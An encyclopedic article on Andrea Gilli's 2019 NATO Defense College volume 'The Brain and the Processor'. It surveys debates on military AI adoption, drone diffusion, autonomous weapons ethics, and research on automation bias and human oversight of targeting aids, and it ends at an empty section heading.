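# "The Brain and the Processor": Andrea Gilli's 2019 NATO volume on human-machine interaction

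## The debate at the NATO Defense College before the volume, 2018 to 2019

*The Brain and the Processor: Unpacking the Challenges of Human-Machine Interaction* is a volume about what changes when soldiers and commanders work with intelligent machines, and what the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) should do about it. The NATO Defense College in Rome published it in December 2019, and the College's announcement (2019) names Andrea Gilli, then a researcher there, as editor. In the year before, the College had held a conference on autonomous machines in war. Gilli had also firmly argued that the alliance had less to fear from artificial intelligence (AI) than many analysts thought.

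### The College, the editor and the terms

General Dwight D. Eisenhower, the first commander of NATO's forces in Europe, proposed the NATO Defense College to train people for key posts in the new alliance. According to the College's *History*, it opened in Paris on 19 November 1951 and moved to Rome after France left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. It teaches senior officers and officials. According to the College's page *Organization*, it also aims to supply policy advice. Its Research Division publishes short briefs and longer papers.

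Gilli joined that division as a senior researcher in October 2018. His CV lists a doctorate from the European University Institute near Florence on cooperation in the European arms industry, research posts in Prague, at Stanford and at Harvard, and two years as an outside adviser to the board of Leonardo, the Italian defence company. He now lectures at the University of St Andrews and remains a non-resident fellow of the College, according to its profile of him.

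Human-machine interaction means any exchange in which a person uses, supervises or works alongside a machine. Armed forces have done this for a long time. *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives autopilots, missile guidance and highly automated missile defence as examples of systems that the US military has run under human supervision. Human-machine teaming is the narrower idea of dividing a task between people and machines so that each does the part it does better. A common example is the loyal wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter. In *Human-Machine Teaming in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Air Power*, Rickli and Mantellassi use this example to argue that the quality of the exchange between pilot and machine matters as much as the machine's technical sophistication.

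Machines differ in how much they decide. A decision support system sorts information or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Both require trust in automation, the willingness to rely on a machine whose workings one cannot fully check. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, accepting its output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice even when that advice is more accurate than one's own judgement.

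### The conference of December 2018

On 10 December 2018, two months after Gilli arrived, the Research Division held a conference on autonomous systems in war. The NATO Defense College's *The Future of Warfare and Autonomous Systems* (2018) reports that more than twenty-five speakers and guests attended from NATO headquarters and agencies, member states, universities, industry and think tanks. Thierry Tardy, the division's director, opened the conference. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies whether robots could make war safer for civilians, gave the keynote.

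Much of the programme covered military operations, the development of new capabilities, law, ethics and diplomacy, as one would expect at that date. NATO was already discussing the ethical question in particular. At NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2018 International Concept Development & Experimentation Conference* (2018), Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations had pointed out that some autonomous systems, such as surface-to-air missile defences, already existed. Franke thought that by far the most revolutionary part of the change would be whether humans delegate life-or-death decisions to machines.

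The College's panels also discussed the biases and flaws that people bring to their dealings with machines, and whether and how armed forces should adapt recruitment, training and tactics. These questions concern the people who use the machines, and they arise for an officer reading a recommendation on a screen as much as for the operator of an armed robot. Banning or permitting autonomous weapons would not settle them. The College reported no answers and thought it was too early to tell accurately where the technology was heading.

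Gilli's CV lists a 2018 workshop called "Future of Warfare: Artificial Intelligence", probably the same event. He says it was held to gather ideas for a NATO strategy on AI and that robotics experts, economists, historians and lawyers took part. He adds that NATO headquarters began work on such a strategy some months later, but does not say that the workshop led to this work.

On the day of the conference, the College also announced a policy brief by Martin Dufour (2018), *Will Artificial Intelligence Challenge NATO Interoperability?* Dufour warned that interoperability, the ability of different NATO members' forces to operate together, could suffer if some allies adopted AI much faster than others.

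### Gilli's case against alarm

Gilli's own brief, *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, followed in February 2019. Many analysts feared that AI, machine learning and big data would upset the balance between states. Gilli (2019) replied that both history and logic are more reassuring, and that NATO should embrace the technology. He attributed part of the alarm to an old fear that machines will revolt, which runs from the Golem to *The Terminator*. He made this point in his opening paragraph, which the College reprinted in its announcement of the brief (2019).

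He starts from the same three trends that opened the College's account of the conference. Processors were improving so fast that the next few years would add more computing power than all of human history. Software was improving too, above all through deep neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. And digital data had been doubling every two years, so that 90 percent of it was less than two years old. (Those two figures are inconsistent, because if data doubles every two years, only half of it is less than two years old. The argument doesn't depend on this.) Algorithms would use the data, take over more human tasks and get cheaper to use, and intelligent machines would then spread across borders and industries, including defence.

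The economic worry was that AI would quickly make some countries rich and leave others behind. Gilli points out that for this to happen, the technology must change the sources of wealth fast, and only some countries must be able to follow. The steam engine took about a century to have its full effect. Computers arrived in the early 1950s but did not significantly affect productivity statistics until the mid-1990s, because a new technology often depends on other technologies, infrastructure and habits that take time to develop. Gilli concedes that electricity and the fuel engine had their effects much faster, but he thinks that a technology with fast and massive effects also becomes available to everyone quickly, so there is little risk of falling behind. He also warns that heavy investment in such a technology can end up subsidising rivals. His inference from fast effects to wide availability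 is shaky, because a technology can quickly benefit whoever has a scarce input it requires, such as skilled people, and stay out of reach for the rest.

Gilli reasons in a similar way about military power. If any actor can easily exploit AI in battle, nobody keeps an advantage for long, because competitors catch up or deploy counter-systems. But NATO would then lose its own lead, which was the original fear. His argument therefore depends mainly on showing that military AI is hard to exploit, a point he supports more fully.

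Gilli argues that winning depends on tactical skill and on beating an enemy who adapts, and that commercial products, which are not designed for combat, are vulnerable to even basic counter-measures. New military technologies also begin with severe trade-offs. In the mid-19th century, the French navy tried to offset British superiority with steam engines, iron hulls and explosive shells. Steam freed ships from the wind but gave them little endurance, the hulls could not stay afloat after a hit, and the shells had a shorter range than solid shot. These inventions took almost a century to transform naval warfare. With software, a simple data-processing error can also send a craft below its maximum depth or above its ceiling, and an enemy can feed a system corrupted data. Gilli concludes that competent armed forces will deploy intelligent machines only as fast as they solve such problems.

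Gilli is least convincing on escalation, the fear that algorithms without judgement or experience will misread an adversary and turn a crisis into a war. He first answers that automation in war is old. Late 19th-century torpedoes corrected their own depth and course, and naval guns soon had mechanical fire control. He then argues that machines create demand for people as well as replacing them. Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Once drones made live video from far away easy to get, armed forces needed much more bandwidth and many more analysts to watch it. Gilli grants that algorithms might still misread signals, and calls the worry reasonable. But he thinks it assumes that countries have battle-proven autonomous systems with all the complements in place, which is extremely hard to achieve.

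That reply is not very convincing. A system can raise a false alarm even if it is no good in battle, and Gilli himself says that immature software fails because of small mistakes. A torpedo's depth control also never had to judge what an enemy intended. Much would depend on whether the officer who received the false alarm believed it. The College's panels had discussed this kind of question in December, but Gilli leaves it aside in the brief.

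Gilli advises NATO not to worry about an AI arms race. He suggests that Vladimir Putin's well-known speech about AI as a key to controlling the world could have been an attempt to spread panic, since Russia lacks the technological base to compete. If Moscow wants to move money from nuclear weapons and submarines into unproven software, he thinks NATO should probably encourage it. But he also wants the alliance to begin a transformation he calls "NATO-mation". It should hone its technological and industrial capabilities to keep its military superiority, prepare for shortages of infrastructure and talent, and make sure that its values and ethical commitments inform the new age. This is consistent with his advice not to worry, because even a slow technology requires an early start if its supporting structure takes years to build.

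### The drone theory behind the brief

The reasoning about complements goes back to work on drones that Gilli did with his twin brother Mauro, also a political scientist. Gilli presented an early version at Columbia University as a doctoral student. Quenqua (2013) reports that the audience included current and former members of the US military, and that many of them were unpersuaded. In Quenqua's account, Gilli showed a slide of a RadioShack remote-control helicopter and asked what type of drones everyone was talking about. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli 2016), the finished article, appeared in *Security Studies*.

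Scholars of international relations widely assumed that military hardware spreads easily. The brothers gave two reasons to doubt it. Making an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields. Adopting the weapon is a separate difficulty, because it requires training, organisation and infrastructure. They tested both claims on loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it), surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such machines.

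*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an excerpt from Gilli and Gilli (2016), illustrates how much support and skill drones require. One high-end drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. In the 2003 Iraq War, the Global Hawk, a long-range surveillance drone, helped to track and destroy 40 percent of Iraqi tanks while flying 3 percent of the surveillance missions, but it could do so only because satellites, command centres and strike jets supported it. Israel had used drones since the 1970s but worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. The United States, which had more experience with drones than any other country, still attributed 40 percent of its drone crashes to human error.

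In a 2014 draft, the brothers had divided the difficulty into the platform, its components and its complements, and the 2019 brief applies much of this scheme to AI. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2014), writing in *Readings*, found the draft plausible on the whole but noticed a pressure that works against its argument. A drone network depends on communications links that an enemy can attack, so armed forces will want to automate parts of the system and perhaps make them autonomous. This complicates the brief's argument, because if software can fly the aircraft and sort the images, the force needs less bandwidth and fewer analysts, and AI eases the constraint that Gilli expected to slow its adoption.

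### Cheap drones and copied software

The most serious objection is that the theory was based on expensive weapons. A Reaper needs satellites and hundreds of staff, while one person can fly a small quadcopter bought in a shop. Software should spread even more easily, since copying a program costs almost nothing and commercial firms have already paid for the laboratories. If so, the industrial part of the brothers' theory hardly applies to AI, and poor states or armed groups could get much of what they need from commercial products.

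The brothers had answered an early form of this argument in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016). Critics said that more than eighty countries already possessed drones. The brothers replied that counting them was like counting trains in the early 20th century without looking at the railway network. They argued that most of these drones performed poorly, that rifle shots or off-the-shelf software could stop them, and that terrorist groups would get more for their money from mortars and car bombs. Others had cited Iraq's air force as proof that drone strikes were spreading, but its first drone strike had killed Iraqi soldiers. On AI, Gilli answers in the brief that commercial technology is fragile in combat and useless without its complements.

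The war in Ukraine has contradicted much of this. Both sides have used small drones on a massive scale, many adapted from commercial models, as the Istituto Affari Internazionali's *Above and Beyond* (2023) reports. The EU Institute for Security Studies (2024) notes that armies now treat many one-way attack drones as consumables, like artillery shells. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried considers the mass deployment of cheap, disposable and networked technologies the war's defining feature. A force that uses drones as ammunition can accept that a rifle can bring one down. The brothers had judged small drones individually, by endurance, sensors and survival, and underrated what they could do in large numbers.

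They have done better on expensive drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed ten years of fighting from Iraq to Ukraine and found that strategic drones had spread little, while tactical ones were widely used. The Center for a New American Security's *Proliferated Drones* similarly argues that basic drone technology is too widespread to stop, but that the United States can still slow the spread of technologies such as stealth and protected communications. Gilli has maintained his sceptical view in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), written with four co-authors.

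The organisational half of the theory also holds, even for cheap drones. Ukraine uses its drones as part of a larger system, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (2026) describes Delta, a Ukrainian digital platform, as a central element of the country's command and control. Western forces have mostly had no dedicated small-drone units, and Kunertova expects them to find it hard to move from single costly platforms to thousands of cheap ones. The Center for European Policy Analysis finds that in a contested environment NATO would struggle to integrate even the drones it has, partly because of limited interoperability, too little capacity to process intelligence, and deficiencies in personnel and training.

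## What the volume says, December 2019

Gilli's *The Brain and the Processor* (2019) is number 6 in the NATO Defense College's series of research papers, although another College page lists it as a policy brief. Antonio Missiroli, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, wrote the foreword, and the College printed the opening of it in its announcement of 10 December 2019. This account covers only that opening, because the chapters were not available and searches found no list of their titles, authors or recommendations.

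### Missiroli's foreword

Missiroli starts by writing that commercial firms, more than arms makers, have driven the rapid growth of digital technology in this century. These firms work far from the usual channels of the defence industry and bring products to market very quickly. States and other groups can buy these products, combine them cleverly, and do damage that was hard to imagine a few decades earlier. Missiroli writes that they can harm armed forces that are superior by traditional measures and, through cyberattacks, civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

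Missiroli is more worried here than Gilli was in the February 2019 brief, where he stressed how fragile commercial products are in combat. The two views are partly compatible, since disrupting a hospital's computers takes much less than winning a battle. But the use of small drones in the war in Ukraine has since supported Missiroli's emphasis more than Gilli's.

Missiroli says emerging and disruptive technologies, NATO's term for new technologies that may change how wars are fought, will change how both the alliance and its adversaries operate. He puts data analytics, AI and autonomy first among them. But he says it is unclear when and how the change will come, and cites the futurist Roy Amara, who held that people overestimate a new technology's effect in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He quotes the writer Alvin Toffler's quip that "the future always comes too fast,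 and in the wrong order".

Amara's law fits Gilli's example of the steam warship, but it is less useful as a forecast because it doesn't specify how long the short term lasts. A planner in 2019 who accepted the law still couldn't tell whether military AI would need five years or fifty. At most, it is a warning against buying immature systems out of enthusiasm and against giving up on the technology when the first ones disappoint. Toffler's remark about the wrong order arguably bears more directly on human-machine interaction. An army can easily acquire software that recommends targets before it has trained officers to judge the recommendations or its lawyers have settled who may act on them.

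Missiroli also thinks these technologies could shift the balance of power among countries and among other actors, even though armed forces had so far made only limited use of them. Gilli had argued in February that such fears were exaggerated. Missiroli doesn't try to settle the matter, but he says access to the technologies and clear ideas about what to use them for will play a key role. If commercial firms sell to nearly everyone, rivals will differ less in their access, and clear ideas will matter more. That is close to Gilli's view that organisation and skill are harder to obtain than hardware.

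Missiroli adds that access and intended use raise important questions about values and norms. For NATO, the hardest was whether a machine should ever decide to kill.

### Arkin's case for robots in war

Ronald Arkin, the keynote speaker at the College's 2018 conference, had argued years earlier that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His view was unusual because most people who worry about autonomous weapons assume that taking the human out makes war less humane.

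He begins with how soldiers behave. Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Arkin traces much of this to the conditions of combat. Soldiers fear dying, feel angry and frustrated, want revenge for dead friends, and cover for each other out of loyalty.

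A robot has none of these motives. Because it has no life to protect, its commanders can order it to hold fire until it is sure of a target, even if the delay means losing the machine. It may also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could follow. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin set out a design for building restraint into the software. One component, which he called an ethical governor, would check each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them.

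Arkin's standard is human conduct, so his robots only have to commit fewer violations than soldiers would in the same situation. He also had in mind robots working alongside soldiers on narrow missions. This makes his position harder to dismiss than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. If such a machine killed fewer civilians, anyone who wanted to ban it would have to justify the additional deaths.

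### Telling civilians from combatants

The ethical governor can only apply its rules if the robot has correctly identified what is in front of it. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. None of these groups has a fixed appearance. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a policeman. Soldiers often decide such cases by asking what the person is trying to do and whether it makes sense in that place. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of Arkin's main opponents in the early debate, doubted that machines could make these judgements.

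The strength of this objection depends partly on the technology, and image recognition has improved enormously since Arkin and Sharkey first argued about it. It also depends on the setting. A weapon that patrols a city will encounter civilians far more often than one that attacks submarines in the open ocean. But better recognition doesn't fully answer the objection, because enemy fighters can learn which signals make a robot hold fire and imitate them. They can also try to make civilians look like targets.

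The absence of fear and anger that Arkin cites helps prevent violations that come from those emotions, but it does little to stop a machine from mistaking a wedding for a gathering of fighters. To show that robots would do better overall, Arkin needs the violations they avoid to outnumber the mistakes they add, and a survey of soldiers' misconduct covers only the violations. Some atrocities are also ordered as a matter of policy. A soldier can refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but a robot's restraint lasts only as long as the people who control its software want it to.

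### Who answers for a mistake

The objection about responsibility would remain even if robots became very accurate. Any machine will sometimes kill the wrong person, and it may then be impossible to hold anyone fairly to account. The programmer may have warned that the system could make such errors, the commander may have had no way to predict this particular error, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of this argument in 2007.

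An autonomous weapon may err in choosing its target, so its failures are only partly comparable to the malfunctions of ordinary weapons. Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that a missile with a broken fin may hit a house, and nobody concludes that missiles are immoral. But a person chose that missile's target, and investigators can ask whether the choice was lawful.

The law could assign responsibility earlier, to the commander who decided to use the weapon in that place or the officials who approved it for service. This works well for recklessness, such as sending a poorly tested robot into a crowded town, but less well when everyone took reasonable care, because criminal guilt usually requires intent or knowledge. In those cases a state could still pay compensation and withdraw the weapon, which is roughly what happens after other accidents. So the gap in responsibility is real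 but narrower than Sparrow implies. It seems a weak reason to reject a weapon that reliably saved many civilian lives, though nobody has shown that such a weapon exists for the crowded places where it would matter most.

### Human control as an answer

Many critics want to avoid both problems by keeping a person in charge. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, argues for requiring "meaningful human control", which would limit weapons' autonomy by reserving certain powers for human operators. It identifies elements of a legal instrument to establish the requirement, such as a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed the subject.

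*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and colleagues, also proposes a framework for such control. The preface expresses the hope that campaigners against "killer robots" will do as well as the campaign against nuclear weapons, which moved from the margins to the mainstream of security policy after it won a treaty and a Nobel Peace Prize. The comparison is optimistic, since the nuclear-armed states have not joined that treaty.

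Human control would give investigators someone to question and bring human judgement back into identifying targets. But it would also bring back the tired and frightened soldier whom Arkin wanted to restrain. It helps only if the operator can understand what the machine proposes, has time to think and is willing to refuse. An operator who approves every target within seconds formally meets the requirement for human control but contributes almost nothing.

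The same difficulty arises with decision support systems, where a person formally makes every decision. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a later policy brief, describes the result as "distributed agency", meaning that people and machines share in a decision to varying degrees, often across several places and networked systems. One program may sort the intelligence and another rank the targets, so that software has excluded most of the alternatives before an officer sees a short list. Even when it is clear which officer signed the order, it is hard to say how far the judgement behind it was the officer's own. According to the brief, armed forces should not treat distributed agency as a simple problem to be fixed, because it raises basic operational, ethical and legal challenges.

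## Research on trust and human oversight up to 2026

How much of a decision remains an officer's own depends partly on how readily the officer accepts the machine's recommendations. Too much trust and too little both do harm. Suppose an aid sorts 1,000 images into military and civilian vehicles and gets 900 right. An operator who approves everything also gets 900 right and adds nothing. A more careful operator corrects half of the aid's 100 errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of its 900 correct answers, gaining 50 and losing 45, for a total of 905. If the operator wrongly overrides 10 percent of the correct answers, the loss rises to 90 and the total falls to 860, which is worse than the machine alone.

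Let *p* be the share of answers the aid gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overrides. The operator improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *wp*. An operator who catches half the errors of a 90 percent accurate aid can wrongly override up to about 5.6 percent of its correct answers before accuracy falls below the aid's own. With a 99 percent accurate aid, that limit falls to about 0.5 percent. The formula counts all errors equally, but mistaking a bus for an army truck may kill everyone on board, while the opposite mistake may only let a truck drive on. An operator who overrides the aid only to spare possible civilians might therefore lower accuracy and still save lives.

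Too much trust in automation and too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification functions of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that established organisational practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

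### Ground troops and drones

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe an early attempt to measure military trust in uncrewed machines, in this case drones. From 2014 to early 2015, they surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers, who help direct air strikes from the ground. They used a snowball sample, in which participants help recruit others. They distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one for it.

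Respondents strongly preferred aircraft with a pilot on board. Almost 90 percent did so when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high (quoted in Anderson, Blair and colleagues, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, 2018). In interviews, controllers chose one crewed A-10 attack jet over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, blamed unfamiliarity, since few troops outside special operations had worked with armed drones. Macdonald and Schneider had tested for such an effect and found that respondents who had controlled armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from the rest. Those who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308). These tests don't rule out an effect of experience, because on average only a fifth of the missions that respondents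 had controlled involved drones.

Anderson and eight co-authors, among them senior drone pilots, replied with combat records. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk. They also faulted the sample because its observers were not qualified to direct air strikes themselves and about half of its Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed planes. The strike records are good evidence that controllers would use drones when lives depended on it, but a controller may pick a Reaper because its missile has a small blast and still feel happier with a crewed plane overhead.

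The Center for a New American Security's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepted that drone pilots had too narrow a view of the battlefield, and argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns. Because a human pilot flew every one of these aircraft and talked to the controller by voice, the survey measured trust in a remote pilot more than trust in software.

### Who follows an algorithm's advice

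Horowitz and Kahn tested trust in software more directly, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

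They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. The results roughly fit. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among participants with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Self-confidence also mattered. Participants who got every practice question wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

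The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Switching is sensible when the advice is right, so a high rate may reflect good judgement and a low rate may reflect stubbornness. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The participants were ordinary adults at home, and trained officers might behave quite differently.

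In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to see which ones affect people's answers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines these officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. In an earlier article for Brookings, Lushenko reported that service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI, and that their willingness to do so depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This counts against the fear that soldiers will trust any machine they are given. However, the evidence concerns what officers say they would trust, and people who describe themselves as cautious may still approve a recommendation quickly when they are tired or under fire.

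### Experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university, using data the earlier study had collected in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

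Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the quality of the advice. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the West Point cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians. Their regression gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because participants' AI background did not predict errors once the model controlled for being a cadet. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets did much better than the civilians in the practice rounds (77 percent correct against 52). The model adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The cadets were probably less prone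 to automation bias, but the study can't establish why.

The other main result is that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and they describe an analysis limited to cases where the AI contradicted the first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 expected if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them. It therefore seems to count as rejections some cases where cadets were already right, the AI agreed and they kept their answer.

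*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a much larger study with a more realistic tool. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions using a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

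This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the system recommends. But aversion is a mistake only when people trust the machine less than its reliability warrants, and refusing a strike that would kill many civilians may be right even if the target is real. It is unclear whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones or merely make them more willing to agree. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

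Australian research raises a third possibility, that soldiers may pay the aid little attention. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a 2024 study in which researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labels what is on the screen. According to an article in the Centre's journal, optimists and pessimists about such tools both assume that soldiers will take account of them, but the article's experiments give reason to doubt this.

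### Training and organisation

In a chapter of *Human, Machine, War*, edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025), Lauren Kahn points out that laboratory studies observe individuals, although organisations decide how those individuals work. Kahn traces automation bias to the operator's knowledge and confidence, the design of the system and its warnings, and the organisation's procedures and culture. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, for instance, investigators agreed that the company had introduced a new automated system without giving pilots enough notice, training or guidance. Better judgement by the pilots would not have made up for being told too little about how the system worked.

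Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, had argued something similar about military command. They think insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate answer to worries about AI. In their view, commanders must understand their artificial teammates well enough to work with and challenge them, which would require changes to training, careers and the design of headquarters. Their paper, for the Royal United Services Institute in London, draws on existing research and interviews. They make a plausible case that trust depends on institutions, but don't test whether the reforms would lead to better decisions.

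Good machines make people careless, which is a practical difficulty for any training programme. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely. Exercises could include deliberate errors, just as airport security staff sometimes face fake weapons in luggage, but this would take up time, and armed forces buy these systems to save time.

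### Decision support in Ukraine and Gaza

Outsiders know that armed forces use AI to help choose targets, but they know much less about how officers respond to it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review the public record on Ukraine, Gaza and the American Project Maven. They warn that it is difficult to identify an AI system's precise role in any particular use of force without privileged access.

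The existence and general purpose of Ukraine's systems are well established. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data, let soldiers search it and make recommendations. Ukraine's defence ministry has announced that Ukrainian forces use Delta at all levels. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites less certain reports that some Ukrainian loitering munitions strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. Whether such munitions count as autonomous weapons depends on whether a person had already chosen the target.

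Few dispute that the Israeli army has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, but how carefully people checked the results is disputed. The best-known account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader at Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and operators reportedly approved some in as little as 20 seconds.

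Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli army has procedural safeguards and promotes critical use of its systems. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how often they refused one, could settle the matter.

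The reports of hasty approval and the experiments in which Israeli personnel showed aversion could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Participants have good reason to be careful when they know researchers are watching, while officers in a real campaign have many targets to review and superiors who want results. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that sound individual judgement will not prevent the harm if procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

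### Can people still oversee the machines?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, is optimistic about oversight. The Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Bryson reviews how the US military and the European Union regulate AI and considers recent apparent failures. She concludes that AI in international security must follow ethical rules, and that humans must create and safeguard those rules. Balis and O'Neill cite an earlier essay by Bryson for the view that nobody needs to trust AI, because people can engineer it for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails.

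Bode doubts that putting a person in the loop achieves this. The person may be merely "ornamental" and still take the blame for an outcome they barely influenced. Operators of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire. Bode also criticises the usual idea of human-machine teaming because handing tasks to machines creates new weaknesses, such as poor vigilance in people who only monitor. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Dorsey and Bo likewise argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight and accountability.

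Bode is clearly right about air defence, where operators must act before an incoming missile hits. Useful human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where to switch the system on and what it may fire at. But an army reviewing a list of suspected fighters largely sets its own pace. Reviewing 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or less than six weeks for twenty officers working eight hours a day. Ten minutes may be far too short for a decision to kill someone, but even an hour each would be feasible with enough staff. To that extent, Bryson is right that oversight is possible.

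But armed forces adopt these systems partly to avoid such staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq War. In the war against Iran in 2026, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An army that added enough reviewers to check every recommendation properly would lose part of that advantage, and it would be most reluctant to add them in a war it feared losing.

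Bode suggests that armed forces track where machines are gaining influence over decisions, and notes that this influence may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. Tracking it would at least direct the reviewers' time to the decisions where a mistake kills someone, but it would not limit the total number of attacks. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) examines how decision support expands the scale and speed at which forces can find and attack lawful targets. Even if officers checked every target carefully and approved only lawful ones, a system that found ten times as many could still lead to far more deaths and destruction.

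## NATO's adoption of AI and Gilli's later work, 2020 to 2026

A year after *The Brain and the Processor*, the College published a more comprehensive set of proposals. *NATO-Mation* (Gilli et al., 2020) was intended to inform the AI strategy that NATO was then preparing. Andrea Gilli wrote it with his brother Mauro, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. General André Lanata, then head of Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO's forces for future wars, wrote the foreword.

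### The "NATO-Mation" paper of 2020

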